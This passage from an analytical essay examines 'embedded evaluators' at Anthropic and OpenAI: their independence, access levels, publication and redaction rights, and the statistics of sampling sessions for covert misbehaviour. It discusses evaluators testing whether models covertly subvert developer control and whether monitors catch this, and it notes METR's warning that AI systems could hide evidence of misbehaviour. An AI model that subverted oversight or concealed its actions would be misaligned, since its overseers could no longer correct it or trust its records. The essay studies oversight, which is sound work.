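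Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. This conflicts with the letter's first condition, because Accenture has other significant business with the developer it evaluates. For illustration, suppose an evaluator earns 10 million a year from the evaluation and 100 million from other work with the same developer. A harsh report then puts 110 million at risk instead of 10 million, and the evaluator can see this even if the developer makes no threats.

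Anthropic justifies choosing Accenture by citing the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a small research group may lack. The agreement is non-exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on any one of them, provided it doesn't also become a business partner of each.

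METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. It raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers the criticism about funding but not about personal ties, which Tirole would also have counted as a channel for favours.

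An unpaid evaluator such as METR can still lose the access it needs to do its work, because the developer decides whether to grant it. The six METR employees at Anthropic use the company's hardware and offices, and a developer could shut out such a team as quickly as federal agencies shut out their inspectors general. Only a body that the developer does not control can guarantee continued access.

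A pooled fund would at least keep an evaluator's fee from depending on its findings. Every developer would pay in according to its size, and the fund's managers would choose and pay the evaluators. The developers would still have some influence if they chose the managers.

### How much evaluators may see

Developers limit access partly because some of the information could help malicious actors, and because details about computing power and training are commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out. Developers also fear that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival.

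The security concern is reasonable, since an evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic had developed by October. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the second get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those at the third also get access close to an employee's. METR is at the third level, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the first.

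OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR is assessing misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for how well it did. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, is helping OpenAI monitor and correct training runs.

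The table sets out the terms of five arrangements at the two developers.

| Arrangement | Work | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Test of the monitoring system by two people in three weeks | OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their devices stayed on site | A broad summary; no right to disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Risks, incidents and company practices; six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto by Anthropic; METR can dispute redactions in public |
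| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | A narrow scope | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Four claims about covert misbehaviour; six people for four months | Agreed models and periods; OpenAI chooses the staff | Conclusions, and an account of how redactions affect them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Review of OpenAI's alignment tests in six weeks | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

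OpenAI's pilots offer more time than the Hugging Face investigation did. Six Apollo researchers have about 500 working days between them over four months, while the three Hugging Face investigators had 18 on site. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would endanger intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest staff to interview, but OpenAI chooses them.

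thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four partners and concludes that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessments are brief, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI answers that it designed the terms with input from the evaluators, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that this is only a first phase. It plans a second assessment of about eight weeks with Transluce in early 2027, with access to more models.

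Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI also objected. All had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled evaluators haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The researchers have a grievance, so their judgement of the company's motives calls for some caution. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees who know about the case may tell an evaluator less than they otherwise would.

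METR had asked for much more in its October proposal for alignment assessments. It wanted outside researchers to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. It also wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, openness about limits on access, and a broad survey of misbehaviour across a developer's models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Within the selected training run, however, METR sets its own priorities and can look at intermediate versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and the monitors' records.

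Goodfire is an outside firm, but it reports its findings mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who may use them to make training safer. It will also publish some of what it learns. Its main reporting line still ends with the people who train the model, inside the operating chain.

### What evaluators may publish

A company's auditor can take a dispute to the board, but an embedded evaluator who disagrees with the developer's leadership has to rely on publishing unless the law provides a higher authority. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters, but Anthropic became more open during its talks with METR.

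A developer with the right to block publication can make serious faults appear rarer than they are. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and find a serious fault in three. If the developer lets them publish all seven clean reports but only one of the bad ones, the public sees a fault in one of eight reports, or 12.5%, when the true share is 30%.

Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments but are blocked from publishing two, and one of the eight published reports finds a fault. If the evaluators may announce that they completed the two unpublished assessments, readers can work out that between one and three of the ten found a fault. The announcement reveals no trade secret, and it makes blocking a report less attractive.

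Apollo Research negotiated a similar right and regards it as essential. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

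METR and Redwood had no such right in the summer. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a summary that could not show where OpenAI had removed something. Both groups said they expected future evaluations to be more open.

A company may want to redact information that it regards as its most valuable intellectual property but that also bears on how dangerous a model is. If METR uses its right to dispute the redaction publicly, readers learn that the two sides disagree, but they can't judge who is right without reading the missing passage. To settle such disputes, METR and the company could agree beforehand on a third person, a common superior for this one question, who would read the passages in confidence and decide whether they meet the agreed grounds for redaction.

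Editing raises a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final text. A developer can use such a review to correct errors, but it can also soften the wording without removing any facts. Publishing the evaluator's text alongside the company's reply would let readers see where they differ.

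Readers also need to check what an evaluation covered. METR's summary addressed whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research and explicitly did not assess whether the model behaves as intended. If the pump-seal company's payment agent ran on this model, the summary would not be evidence that the agent obeys an inspector's hold.

### What a clean report would establish

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on four:

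- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Specific claims make it harder for a developer to answer a bad finding by redefining what it meant. They also differ in how much evidence they need. A single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim, but no sample of records can prove it. If a fraction *p* of all sessions contains an attempt, the chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions contain none is

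P(none found) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose Apollo examined 3,000 random sessions and found no attempts, and that it would have recognised any that were there. If one session in a thousand contained an attempt, Apollo would still find none about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So, at 95% confidence, as many as 1,000 sessions in a million could contain an attempt. To bring that figure down to ten, Apollo would have to read about 300,000 sessions and find no attempts.

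No team of six can read that many, so it would have to rely on AI monitors. The answer to the third claim would then depend on the fourth. The evaluators can test the monitors with planted cases, as the audit committee does with false invoices, and check the claims about monitoring that monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wants developers to protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other critical security systems.

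The second claim depends on who runs the tests. If demanding tests find no subversion, the model may be safe, or the testers may have missed a situation that triggers it. Testing by several separate evaluators would help distinguish these possibilities, but only if they don't all use the same methods.

This is also a reason to worry about having too few evaluators. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods would affect the assessments of both. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. But detecting covert misbehaviour takes rare skills, and Apollo Research argues that specialists can develop these more cheaply if they work with several developers. The letter's second condition, several specialised evaluators at each developer, would keep much of that advantage.

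### Promises and duties

The developers' promises let them choose the evaluators, limit the scope and end the arrangement, subject to any contract they have signed. They can also deliver less than they promised. Altman offered access like an employee's in September, but OpenAI agreed to much narrower terms in November.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, at the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary, so an evaluator cannot use it to compel a developer to grant access, though a signatory that breaks it may face embarrassment and political pressure.

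Public authorities can act without a developer's invitation. The United States Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of AI developers, and in November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court has not yet ruled on this allegation. A court can order a company to produce documents and can settle a dispute over them, so it provides an authority over both evaluator and developer, which they otherwise lack. But courts usually act after the harm, and a case may take years.

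The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates duties that apply before anyone sues. Providers of general-purpose models with what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate and test them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and impose fines. Developers can use the accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories to the code commit to using independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as a model that is demonstrably as safe as one that has already passed.

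An expert the Commission appoints comes closer to Ghanem's highest grade of control than any of the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI, because the developer doesn't choose the expert or decide whether to admit one. The expert would still need the skills, time and knowledge of the company's systems that embedded evaluators acquire by working there. A regulator could get both independence and this expertise by selecting evaluators itself, requiring developers to admit them, and deciding disputes over access and redactions.
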